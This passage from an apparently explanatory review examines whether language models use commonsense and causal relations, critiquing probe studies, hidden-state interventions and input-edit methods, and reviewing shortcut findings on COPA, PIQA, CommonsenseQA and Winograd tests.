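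The results by layer also give some reason to doubt that the model "retains" the information. In that model, the supervised probe scored at most 0.59 on HANS at each of the first 21 layers, then 0.69, 0.72 and 0.67 at the last three. The probe seems to depend on information that the last layers compute, or at least make easier to read, rather than on information kept from earlier layers. The study covers sentence structure in one model, so it shows that this kind of gap can occur, but not how common it is for commonsense relations.

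### Hazards in medical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a larger gap in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave the model 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. The model identified 45% of the hazardous cases, while a linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.982, meaning that the probe had a 98.2% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one.

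Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two numbers measure different things. The 45% leaves out how often the model correctly recognised harmless cases, which was 84%. For a yes-or-no answer, AUROC is the average of these two rates, about 0.65, so the comparable gap is 33 points.

The probe also had a possible shortcut. A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and the rest were real patient messages. The written cases included 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A rule that only detected which set a case came from would have this AUROC:

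(1 + 132/144 − 68/256) / 2 = 0.83

The probe did much better than that, so the source of the cases cannot explain its whole score. But without separate results for the two sets, it is unclear how much of the remaining gap concerns hazards. Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model by changing its hidden states, and their best attempt fixed only 24% of the missed hazards.

### Causal questions that contradict common sense

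The study closest to commonsense relations is *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), which reports a gap of about 50 points on questions about cause and effect. Its main questions come from CLadder, a dataset of 10,000 items. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), CLadder's developers started with causal diagrams, computed the correct answers with a program and then translated the questions into ordinary language.

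Ding and Zhang used 80 items whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, using items that agree with common sense. They then tested the probe on the 80 items and compared its accuracy with the accuracy of the model's Yes or No answers. The table shows seven of their nine main models.

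| Model | Probe accuracy | Answer accuracy | Share of "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.969 | 0.350 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.994 | 0.475 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.487 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.981 | 0.487 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.975 | 0.475 | 1.00 |

Across all nine models, the probe scored at least 0.969, while the models' answers scored between 0.350 and 0.525. The choice of layer makes little difference, since every probe scored at least 0.919 at layers 8 and 16, which Ding and Zhang had fixed in advance. Applying the model's output step to the middle layers gave at most 0.583, so the probe found a pattern that the output step would not have turned into an answer.

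Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer supported by the evidence but reply from common sense instead. This conclusion requires the probe and the answers to test the same thing, and there are signs that they don't. Each item has a reversed version that swaps cause and effect, and the probe's task appears to have been to tell the two versions apart. The probe scores of 0.969 and 0.994 fit this reading, because they match 155 and 159 correct out of 160 and are impossible with 80 items. The answer scores fit 80 items marked with CLadder's own answers. A probe that distinguishes questions that run from cause to effect from those that don't could score 100% without detecting the answer to the original question.

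Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their direction label is partly confounded with the format of the question. In their control, which gave each pair of concepts a random label, probes scored 0.64 to 0.69 on average, for a selectivity of 0.30 to 0.36. This control cannot rule out the confound because the original and reversed questions shared the same random label, so it could not detect a cue that distinguishes the two versions.

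Tests on new wording gave mixed results. When Ding and Zhang trained the probe on one of five phrasings and tested it on another, its accuracy averaged 0.672 and was at chance for some pairs of phrasings. On CounterBench, a different set of causal questions with invented words, the probe scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two types of question at layer 24, but only 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16. The probe seems to detect something more general than one phrasing, but much less reliably than its main scores suggest.

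### Common sense or guessing?

The answers do not look like a return to common sense. If the evidence always points away from common sense, a model that always follows common sense should get every answer wrong. A model that follows common sense on a share *s* of the items and the evidence on the rest would have an accuracy of 1 − *s*. A score of 0.50 could therefore come from following each on half the items, or from guessing.

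The items that agree with common sense help distinguish these explanations, because a model that falls back on common sense should do well on them.

| Behaviour | Accuracy when evidence contradicts common sense | Accuracy when evidence agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Always follows common sense | 0 | 1 |
| Follows each half the time | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guesses | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
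| Qwen 2.5 7B, measured | 0.500 | 0.537 |

Qwen 2.5 7B behaved much more like a model that guesses. Several of the other models were strongly biased towards one answer. Two answered "Yes" to all 80 items, which gave them an accuracy of 0.475 because "Yes" is correct for that share of the items. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between −0.06 and 0.08 for every main model except the smallest. A model that consistently followed common sense would have a kappa close to −1. The smallest model's kappa was −0.26, which shows some tendency to give the wrong answer.

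Also, common sense may not always give an opposite answer. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (2024) describes these CLadder items as familiar concepts joined by fictional causal links. Common sense gives a clear answer on whether smoking prevents lung cancer, but it may give none for other combinations. A model that relied on common sense would then have to guess on those items, so its accuracy could be well above zero.

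Ding and Zhang have better evidence of systematic errors from a different wording that asks directly whether one thing caused the other. The right answer was always "Yes", and Qwen 2.5 7B gave it on only 26% of the items. But a general tendency to say "No" would produce the same result. The version without instruction training scored 31% on these items and only 39% on items that agree with common sense, so a bias towards "No" probably explains most of that version's errors.

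Qwen 2.5 7B was right 98.8% of the time when choosing between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one from effect to cause. The right arrow was apparently always option A, but a preference for "A" is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same model chose A only 37.5% of the time when A and B stood for "Yes" and "No". The model's answers therefore also reflect the direction that the probe detects, at least when the question takes this form. This makes it less likely that the model cannot express the direction, and more likely that the ordinary Yes/No questions require something else.

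### Erasing, pushing and replacing the hidden state

Ding and Zhang also changed Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden states to see whether its answers would change. They ran three experiments, all at the last layer. In the first, they found the main direction along which the hidden states for original and reversed questions differ, then erased it. This reduced the difference between the model's next-word probabilities for the two versions by 96.3% over 30 pairs, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect.

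This shows that the direction affects the model's output, but not that it represents causation, because removing the main difference between two sets of hidden states tends to make the outputs more alike, whatever that difference is. Ding and Zhang also tried LEACE, an erasure method designed to remove everything a linear probe could use to predict the label, and the difference in outputs fell by only 21.6%. If the model's output depended mainly on the information the probe reads, LEACE should have had a much larger effect.

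The second experiment pushed the hidden states along the same direction, towards values typical of commonsense items. Accuracy stayed between 0.487 and 0.512, compared with 0.500 before the push. With 80 items, the experiment could not have detected a change of less than about ten points. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a push that turned every answer into "Yes" would correct some answers and make others wrong, so accuracy might barely change. The share of "Yes" answers is more informative, but even the strongest push raised it only from 0.675 to 0.713.

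In the third experiment, Ding and Zhang replaced the whole hidden state of the last token. For each of 42 items the model had answered wrongly, they substituted the hidden state from a commonsense item it had answered correctly.

| Replacement at the last layer | Correct answers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| The item's own hidden state | 0 |
| Average difference between the two groups added | 8 |
| Hidden state from a random item | 13 |
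| Hidden state from a matched, correctly answered item | 24 |

They interpret the rise from 0 to 24, or 57%, as evidence that the full hidden state can correct the answer. But they replace the state at the last layer, where only the output step remains, so the model gives the answer it would have given to the other item. Because that answer is "Yes" or "No", it will often be right for the original question by chance. The experiment does not test whether the model could have used the information already in its hidden state for the original question. Replacing the state at an earlier layer would leave the model some computation to do with it.

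### Results on controlled questions

Because of the problem with question format, Ding and Zhang base their claim about the probe on a more carefully controlled set of questions, divided into six groups of 24. In two groups, one thing directly causes another. In the others, the two things share a common cause, are only correlated, or appear in a text whose causal wording contradicts the evidence. Some groups also have matching observed statistics, so only information about an intervention reveals the right answer.

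On these questions, the probe and the model's own answers were both right on every item, for Qwen 2.5 14B and for Mistral 7B, so there was no gap between them. Ding and Zhang write that the gap persists in this test, but only the probe's accuracy does. Because both models answered every question correctly, they had no unexpressed knowledge for the probe to reveal.

In one variation, the gap reversed. When Ding and Zhang trained the probe without two of the groups, its accuracy on one of them dropped to 0.083 (two of 24 items), while the model still answered all 24 correctly. A researcher who relied only on the probe would have concluded that the model lacked the information.

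Shortening the wording for Mistral 7B did produce a gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. The model answered "Yes" to every question about two things that are only correlated, although the right answer was "No", while the probe still classified every item correctly. This is a clearer example than the 80 original items because the probe and the answers concern the same distinction. But it covers only one phrasing of one group of questions, and the scores do not show that the model failed to use the information. The model may have used it and still answered "Yes" because the shorter wording favored that answer more strongly.

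## How do input edits test whether a model relies on a relation?

To test whether a model relies on a relation, a researcher edits the input text so that the relation no longer holds and checks whether the model's answer changes. This requires only the model's answers, or preferably their probabilities, so it also works on commercial systems whose hidden states outsiders cannot read.

### Two kinds of edit

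Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the reasoning behind such tests to the philosopher David Lewis. Under Lewis's definition, one event depends causally on another if it would happen with the other event but not without it.

A relation-changing edit tests the second condition, because the relation no longer holds in the edited text. But a changed answer is weak evidence by itself, because some models change their answers after almost any edit. So researchers also need relation-preserving edits, which change the text but not the correct answer.

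| Model's behaviour | After a relation-changing edit | After a relation-preserving edit |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the relation | Answer changes | Answer stays |
| Ignores the edited words | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| Reacts to any edit | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Relies on another cue | Depends on whether the edit changes the cue | Depends on whether the edit changes the cue |

Most of the difficulty comes from the case in the last row. If a relation-changing edit also changes the other cue, and a relation-preserving edit doesn't, the model will appear to rely on the relation even if it relies only on that cue.

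In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced a similar pair of tests adapted from software engineering. An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output the same, such as changing the city in a complaint about an airline. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. When the researchers added phrases like "You are lame" to messages about airlines, Google's 2019 sentiment analysis system rated the message as clearly more positive in 34.6% of cases. Neither test requires the correct label for the original text, because each only compares two outputs.

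### Measuring the effect

Suppose a model has to choose between "popped" and "stayed whole" after reading a text *x*. The log-odds of the two answers are:

L(x) = ln [ P(popped | x) / P(stayed whole | x) ]

A positive value favours "popped", and zero means that the answers are equally likely. The effect of an edit is the change in log-odds:

Δ = L(edited text) − L(original text)

If each answer is a single token, L is the difference between the two scores the model's output step assigns. For longer answers, a researcher can sum each answer's token log-probabilities, as Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) do in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, but this matters less for Δ because the same two answers appear before and after the edit.

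Log-odds can detect changes that accuracy misses. If an edit lowers the probability of "popped" from 0.95 to 0.75, and "stayed whole" is the only other option, the model still chooses "popped", but the log-odds of "popped" fall from 2.94 to 1.10.

The next step is to compare the average size of the effect for the two kinds of edit:

M_change = average of |Δ| over relation-changing edits

M_keep = average of |Δ| over relation-preserving edits

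If the model relies on the relation, M_change should be much larger than M_keep, and the relation-changing edits should move the log-odds towards the new correct answer. The direction needs a separate check because absolute values don't show it.

Averaging the signed changes has the opposite problem, since shifts in different directions cancel out. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses a signed average to measure how much a concept, such as food quality in a restaurant review, affects a model's output. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) reports both kinds of average for probes that measure a reviewer's opinion of the service. Edits that changed only the opinion of the food typically shifted the score by 0.07 on the signed average and 0.25 on the absolute one, where 1 is the gap between good and bad service.

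A model can also split its probability between different wordings of the same answer, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes. If changing "knife" to "needle" makes "burst" more likely at the expense of "popped", the log-odds will fall even though the total probability that the balloon bursts is the same. Adding the probabilities of "popped", "burst" and similar words would fix this.

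Which words a researcher scores also matters. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) tested whether context can make an implausible event plausible. The probability of the critical word changed as expected about 95% of the time, but the probability of the whole sentence was not a reliable guide.

In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) examined whole-text scores. They compared texts that differ in one or a few words and measured how much of the difference in the model's token-by-token predictions came from those words. When a real word replaced one word in a list of nonsense words, it accounted for most of the difference. In two tests of grammar, the critical words accounted for at most half of the difference, even when the model preferred the right sentence.

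Prins and colleagues conclude that models use cues other than the expected ones. They may be right, but changing a word should also affect how well a model predicts the words after it, even if the model uses the expected cue. The balloon test avoids this problem by scoring the same two answers each time.

### An invented example: knife, needle, pillow and spoon

In this made-up example, the original text is "A knife touched the balloon. The balloon …", and the model chooses between "popped" and "stayed whole". To test whether the choice depends on the object being sharp, a researcher replaces "knife" with "needle", "pillow", and "spoon" in turn. A needle is also sharp, while a pillow and a spoon are not. But people often mention spoons together with knives, which they rarely do with pillows.

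| Object | Sharp? | Associated with knives? | Right answer | Log-odds, model A | Log-odds, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife (original) | Yes | – | popped | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Needle | Yes | Somewhat | popped | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Pillow | No | No | stayed whole | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Spoon | No | Strongly | stayed whole | −2.2 | 2.6 |

The needle shifts the log-odds by 0.2 in model A and 0.6 in model B, while the pillow shifts them by 5.5 in both. These two edits alone suggest that both models rely on sharpness, but the results would also fit a model that has learned that knives pop balloons and treats other words according to how closely it associates them with "knife".

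The spoon distinguishes between the two explanations. It changes model A's log-odds by −5.2, making "stayed whole" about 9 times as likely as "popped". It changes model B's log-odds by only −0.4, leaving "popped" about 13 times as likely as "stayed whole". Model A responds to the loss of sharpness and model B to the association with knives.

If the two influences add, the same numbers can be used to estimate each one roughly. Replacing "knife" with "spoon" removes sharpness but keeps most of the association, so the resulting shift measures the effect of sharpness. Replacing "spoon" with "pillow" removes the association, so that shift measures the association's effect.

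| Step | What it removes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife → spoon | Sharpness | −5.2 | −0.4 |
| Spoon → pillow | Association with knives | −0.3 | −5.1 |

A real model could easily use both. The averages are much less informative than this breakdown. For model B, M_change is 2.95 (the average of 5.5 and 0.4) and M_keep is 0.6, so the relation-changing edits appear to have almost five times the effect of the relation-preserving edit. The researcher has to report cases like the spoon separately.

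The spoon does not rule out every shortcut. Model A may have memorised which objects pop balloons, since "needle" and "balloon" must often appear together. Testing objects that people seldom mention with balloons, such as a fish hook and a bar of soap, would help rule this out.

### Designs for input edits

Researchers edit texts in several ways, which differ in what they hold fixed. The examples below are invented, and all but the last two start from the knife and balloon.

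| Design | Edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | "A knife touched" → "A pillow touched" | popped → stayed whole |
| Removal | "A knife touched" → "Something touched" | popped → unclear |
| Negation | "touched" → "did not touch" | popped → stayed whole |
| Paraphrase | "touched" → "came into contact with" | popped → popped |
| Invented word | "A florp, which is very sharp, touched" → "A florp, which is very soft, touched" | popped → stayed whole |
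| Premise against common sense | "A pillow touched" → "Pillows here are covered in needles. A pillow touched" | stayed whole → popped |

The term minimal pair comes from linguistics, where it means two words that differ by one sound, such as "pat" and "bat". Tests of language models first used such pairs mainly for grammar. Ivanova and colleagues adapted the method to everyday knowledge by pairing two contexts with two target sentences. In one context, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left. In the other, Ali turns right. The targets are "The piano is right of Ali" (T₁) and "The piano is left of Ali" (T₂). A model has to satisfy two conditions:

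P(T₁ | turns left) > P(T₁ | turns right)

P(T₂ | turns right) > P(T₂ | turns left)

Each condition compares the probability of the same target sentence in two contexts, so a model can't succeed just by assigning one target a higher probability in general.

A minimal edit may still change several words. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) defines edits by the concept they remove, add or replace. Replacing the man in "a man and his son" with a woman gives "a woman and her son", which changes two words but only one concept.

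**Contrast sets** extend minimal pairs to existing tests. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test items from ten datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. For example, in a question about the order of events, "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" became "before she was picked". The experts did not choose edits by whether they fooled a model, because that would have tailored the test to that model's weaknesses.

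One model's score on a reading test that involves numbers fell from 79.9 on the original items to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it answered every item correctly in only 39.0% of the sets. On film reviews, model accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people did about equally well on both versions (94.3% and 93.9%). These models are older, but the human scores still show that the edited reviews were not simply harder.

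Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can reveal a model's failures but can't confirm that it has learned the right rule, because nobody can test every possible edit. The balloon example has the same limitation.

**Counterfactually augmented data** is training data that includes similar edits. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to reverse the opinion in a film review, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on 1,700 original reviews was 79.3% accurate on other originals but 55.7% accurate on edited ones. When trained on both kinds, it was about 82% accurate on originals and 92% on edited reviews. Words like "horror" and "romantic" had helped to predict the label in the original reviews, but workers left them unchanged, so they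 occurred equally with both labels in the combined data.

This method changes what a model relies on, so it can't show what the model relied on before. The phrase "no unnecessary changes" also defines an edit loosely. When two workers edited the same review, the parts they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average.

Removing part of the input tests whether a model can still answer correctly without information it should need. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, start from sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", where the model must work out what "it" refers to. They delete the two objects, or keep only "because it is too large". People can't solve what remains, so a model that does better than chance must be using some other cue.

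Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, removed the question instead. Their items give an event and ask for either its cause or its effect, and they replaced this instruction with a random choice between the two. Half the items then still have the right instruction, while the other half no longer have a right answer. A model that uses the instruction should therefore score about:

(original accuracy + 50%) / 2

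For DeBERTa, a 2020 model with an original accuracy of 91.6%, this gives 70.8%. DeBERTa actually scored 87.8%, so it mostly chose answers without regard to whether the item asked for a cause or an effect.

Negation is an easy way to reverse an answer, but it may not test whether the model relies on the intended relation. "The knife did not touch the balloon" tests whether the model notices that there was no contact. To test reliance on sharpness, the edit would have to change how sharp the knife is, as in "The knife, which was completely blunt, touched the balloon".

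Paraphrasing a question shows how much a model's answer depends on wording alone. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that, for questions about which languages a person speaks, the larger version of BERT ranked the right answer first 3.90% of the time with one phrasing and 65.44% with another. It gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". The effect of an edit that changes the relation is therefore little evidence of reliance unless it is larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

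Researchers also have to check that a paraphrase preserves the right answer. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) automates this check for logic puzzles by translating each puzzle into symbols and using a theorem prover to keep only edits that leave the conclusion unchanged. Nothing comparable exists for commonsense relations, so people have to judge the edits.

If the object has an invented name such as "florp", the model can't recall any specific fact about it, so it has to combine the stated sharpness with what it knows about balloons. This tests whether the model uses sharpness when the text mentions it, but not whether it knows that needles are sharp.

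When a premise contradicts common sense, the text and the model's associations favour different answers. For example, if the text describes a pillow covered in needles and the model predicts that it popped a balloon, the usual association between pillows and softness did not decide the answer. If the model predicts that the balloon stayed whole, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on that association or misinterpreted the unusual premise.

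### Group scoring

Ordinary accuracy gives a model credit for each answer separately. A model that always says "popped" gets half of a balanced set right, although it never responds to an edit. Elazar and colleagues instead give each group of related items the score of its worst member:

group score = min(score₁, score₂, …)

The two items in each pair have opposite right answers, and a pair counts only when the model answers both correctly. Guessing gives a 50% chance of being right on each item and a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of being right on both. The following figures are for invented models.

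| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 50% | 25% |
| Always says "popped" | 50% | 0% |
| Solves half the pairs and guesses on the rest | 75% | 62.5% |
| Solves half the pairs and ignores the edit on the rest | 75% | 50% |

The last two models have the same accuracy, but group scoring shows that one of them responds to edits less often. In general, if accuracy on such pairs is *a*, the group score can range from 2*a* − 1 to *a*.

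Ivanova and colleagues use a more lenient rule that gives half a point when a model satisfies only one of the two conditions, so chance remains 50%. Larger groups make the test stricter. In the balloon example, model B answers three of the four items correctly, so its accuracy is 75% but its group score is 0. The chance of guessing all four correctly is 6.25%.

Elazar and colleagues point out that group scoring does not remove shortcuts. If every item in a group contains its own shortcut to the right answer, a model can still get them all right. Group scoring also ignores the size of an effect, so it can complement the log-odds measure but not replace it.

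### Edits that change more than the relation

Replacing "knife" with "pillow" also changes how common the word is, which other words the model associates with it and how natural the sentence sounds. Any of these could affect the answer. Ivanova and colleagues found that word frequency and sentence length both helped predict models' accuracy. Changing names and objects that should not have mattered shifted some models' accuracy by up to 7 percentage points.

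One remedy is to balance the data so each word occurs equally often with each answer. For example, the right answer to "A knife touched the bowling ball" is "stayed whole", so adding such items would stop "knife" from predicting "popped" by itself.

Another check is to compare the edit with a placebo edit. Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved probe scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between the two classes. A larger shift from the real edit is therefore unlikely to be just a reaction to changed wording. However, the comparison is too lenient if the placebo changes the text less than the real edit does.

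Han and Wang used a matched control for a different kind of edit. They added the event itself as a third possible answer, which closely resembles the question but is wrong because nothing causes itself. The larger BERT model's accuracy was 11.6% with this option and 59.3% when the third option was an unrelated sentence. Because a third option makes any question harder, only the difference between these two figures shows the effect of the resemblance.

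Klein's experiments also show that input edits can test a probe. The probes learned to predict the opinion of the service from reviews in which it matched the opinion of the food 90% of the time. Among probes that did this about equally well on Qwen 2.5 7B, changing only the opinion of the food shifted the score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. The same test could show whether an IsA probe responds to a general word like "animal" even when the relation doesn't hold.

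An edit may also fail to change the right answer as intended. For example, a needle that only brushes against a balloon might not pop it. Ivanova and colleagues found a similar problem in an item that treated a cooler inside a car as hidden from view, although people could see it through the window. The obvious remedy is to have people check each edit.

Using language models as judges is cheaper but less reliable. Klein had two models check each edit without telling them which text was the original. In the four main settings, they accepted 41% to 93% of the edits, depending on the dataset. But in a further check, language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as broken or as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact.

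Validation can also be circular. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns that if the judges prefer the same sentences as the models under test, they will discard the items those models get wrong.

### A second cue that keeps the answer fixed

An edit that changes the relation can also have no effect on a model that relies on it. Suppose the text is "A knife touched the balloon, and everyone jumped at the bang". If "knife" were replaced with "pillow", the model would probably still answer "popped", because the bang is enough to suggest it. The model might still have used the knife's sharpness in the original.

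Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it. Mueller mainly discusses components inside a network, but the problem applies equally to cues in a text.

The remedy is to test the cues separately and together. A researcher could remove the bang and then replace the knife, or add each cue to a neutral text and see whether it is enough to produce "popped". Mueller recommends both removing a cause where it is present and adding it where it is absent. Measuring log-odds also helps, because removing one cue may change the answer's probability even when a second cue keeps the answer the same.

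### Edited text that is unlike training text

An edit may change a model's output because the new text is strange. This is most likely when the edit deletes words or adds a premise such as needle-covered pillows, but careful human edits can be recognisable too. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish edited film reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

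Human editors can keep the text coherent, and researchers can leave out edits to which the model assigns a much lower probability than the original. When an edit that changes the relation has to make the text strange, the relation-preserving edit should be equally strange. For example, "Pillows here are covered in postage stamps" is a suitable comparison for "Pillows here are covered in needles". If both premises raise the probability of "popped", the oddity of the text is probably the cause.

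### From the text to the hidden states

Even a well-controlled edit shows only that the answer depends on the changed text. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes that replacing a repeated name tests whether the model is sensitive to the repetition, but not where or how the model uses that information.

Changing "knife" to "spoon" can alter the hidden states of that word and every later token. Some of those changes may reflect sharpness, others may reflect how often the word occurs with "fork", and many may have no influence on the answer. Model A's log-odds would look the same whether the model had a general representation of sharpness or a separate memory for each object.

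Adding a probe doesn't solve this problem, because an edit can change both the probe's prediction and the model's answer even when the answer doesn't depend on the information the probe uses. To test for that dependence, a researcher has to change the hidden states directly while keeping the text the same.

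## What have input edits shown about commonsense relations?

Researchers have been editing the inputs of commonsense tests since at least 2019. Most of these experiments used BERT and other models of its generation, so the scores are out of date. The experiments still show which shortcuts a model can take and which edits expose them. Two studies from 2025 provide some evidence about newer models.

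### Cause and effect: COPA

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) tests everyday knowledge of causes and effects. Each item describes an event and asks which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect. For example, if a man broke his toe, "He dropped a hammer on his foot" is a more plausible cause than "He got a hole in his sock".

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on the two alternatives without the event (*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, 2019). The items can't be solved without the event, so the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 59.6% of the time.

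The clues were very common words. In 106 of the 500 training items, "a" occurs in only one of the two alternatives, and that alternative is right 57.5% of the time. "The" is instead a clue to the wrong alternative. In the 85 items where only one alternative contains it, that alternative is right 38.8% of the time. Each clue is weak alone, but a rule that used the five most widespread clues and guessed on the remaining items would be right about 57% of the time on the training set, if no two clues ever applied to the same item.

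Training a model without the event shows that a shortcut exists, but it doesn't show whether a model trained with the event uses that shortcut. To test this, Kavumba and colleagues divided the test items into 190 "easy" items, which RoBERTa got right without the event in all three training runs, and 310 "hard" items, which were the rest. They then tested models trained on complete items.

| Model | Training data | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
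|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original COPA | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT | Balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa | Original COPA | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced COPA | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

BERT's 12-point gap on the original data suggests that it relied partly on the shortcut, though the gap probably overstates how much. An older method that only counts how often words occur together, and was never trained on COPA, also did better on the easy items (75.3% against 69.0%), so some of them must be easier for other reasons. The hard items also contain clues, and in many of them the clues probably favour the wrong answer, which would pull BERT's score below what it would get without clues.

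Balanced COPA adds a mirrored version of every training item, which keeps the two alternatives but changes the event so that the other alternative becomes right. In one original item, the stain came out of the shirt because "I bleached the shirt", not because "I patched the shirt". In the mirrored item, the event is that the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching is the right answer. Every alternative is right once and wrong once, so a rule that ignores the event scores exactly 50%.

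After training on this version, BERT did equally well on easy and hard items. Part of the improvement came from having twice as many training items, since a gap of 4 points between easy and hard items remained when the balanced set was cut to the original size. The results are still evidence that BERT learned to use the event when the shortcut stopped working, but it may have just picked the alternative closer to the event in topic, without regard to causation.

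Han and Wang tested that possibility in 2021 by adding the event itself as a third answer choice. This distractor reduced performance much less for three newer models than for BERT.

| Model | Unrelated third answer | Event as third answer | Drop in points | Drop after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 59.3% | 11.6% | 48 | 50 |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.3% | 66.7% | 17 | 20 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 86.7% | 71.9% | 15 | 25 |
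| DeBERTa-large | 90.8% | 77.9% | 13 | 12 |

All four models tended to choose the sentence that most resembled the event. Training on Balanced COPA increased this tendency in three of them, so removing one shortcut had apparently strengthened another. Han and Wang suggest this happened because each pair of alternatives appears twice in the balanced data.

But an answer that repeats the question is odd, and COPA has no examples that would train a model to reject it. Han and Wang's other test avoids this problem. For each of 500 events, they offered a real cause and a real effect as the two alternatives, then asked for the cause in one item and the effect in another. For "The accident was my fault", the cause is "I was absent-minded" and the effect is "I felt guilty". A model that chooses the same sentence both times scores 50%.

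BERT scored 51.5%, so its answers hardly depended on what the question asked for. DeBERTa scored 72.3%, compared with 91.6% on ordinary COPA. A score of 72.3% requires correct answers to both questions for at least 44.6% of the events, so DeBERTa did use the direction of causation some of the time. It seems to have answered many ordinary items correctly by relying on similarity of topic. When Han and Wang trained it to rate the alternatives equally if the order of cause and effect was reversed, its score rose to 86.3%.

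### Missing questions and swapped words

Not every commonsense test has shortcuts like COPA's. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco et al. (2021) trained RoBERTa on partial inputs from several tests. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two methods achieves a practical goal, such as filtering water at a campsite, a task close to ConceptNet's UsedFor relation. RoBERTa chose the right method 79.5% of the time with the goal and 73.5% without it. On CommonsenseQA, the multiple-choice test built from ConceptNet, it scored 73.8% with the question and 21.8% without it, where guessing gives 20%.

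A high score on PIQA is therefore poor evidence that a model relates methods to goals. CommonsenseQA passes this check, which shows that the answer depends on the question, but not which part of the question matters or whether the model uses the ConceptNet relation.

Branco and colleagues also replaced words with near-synonyms. RoBERTa's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 73.8% to 53.6%, and on PIQA from 79.5% to 30.6%, well below chance. In a school science question, changing "ability" to "capacity" in a wrong answer made the model choose it.

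These drops show sensitivity to wording, but they do not measure how often an ordinary rewording would cause a mistake. TextFooler, the software that made the edits, searches for replacements that change the model's answer, so a score can fall below chance. Such software can also introduce grammatical errors or change the meaning, although Branco and colleagues used strict settings to limit this.

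### Winograd sentences

The sentence about the trophy that doesn't fit into the suitcase comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 items that experts wrote mostly in pairs. Changing "too large" to "too small" changes what "it" refers to from the trophy to the suitcase. Crowd workers later wrote a much larger set, WinoGrande. Elazar and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on both sets, with and without the parts of the sentence that a person would need to answer correctly. The group score counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right.

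| Test | Input | Ordinary accuracy | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Winograd | Two objects deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Winograd | Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande | Full sentence | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande | Two objects deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande | Only the part with the pronoun | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Either | Guessing | 50% | 25% |

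On the full Winograd sentences, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 89.7% and a group score (the share of pairs with both sentences answered correctly) of 79.4%. This is the lowest group score that accuracy allows, so RoBERTa never got both sentences of a pair wrong. It answered 108 of the 136 pairs correctly. In the other 28 it chose the same object both times, so all of its mistakes were cases where it failed to change its answer after the edit.

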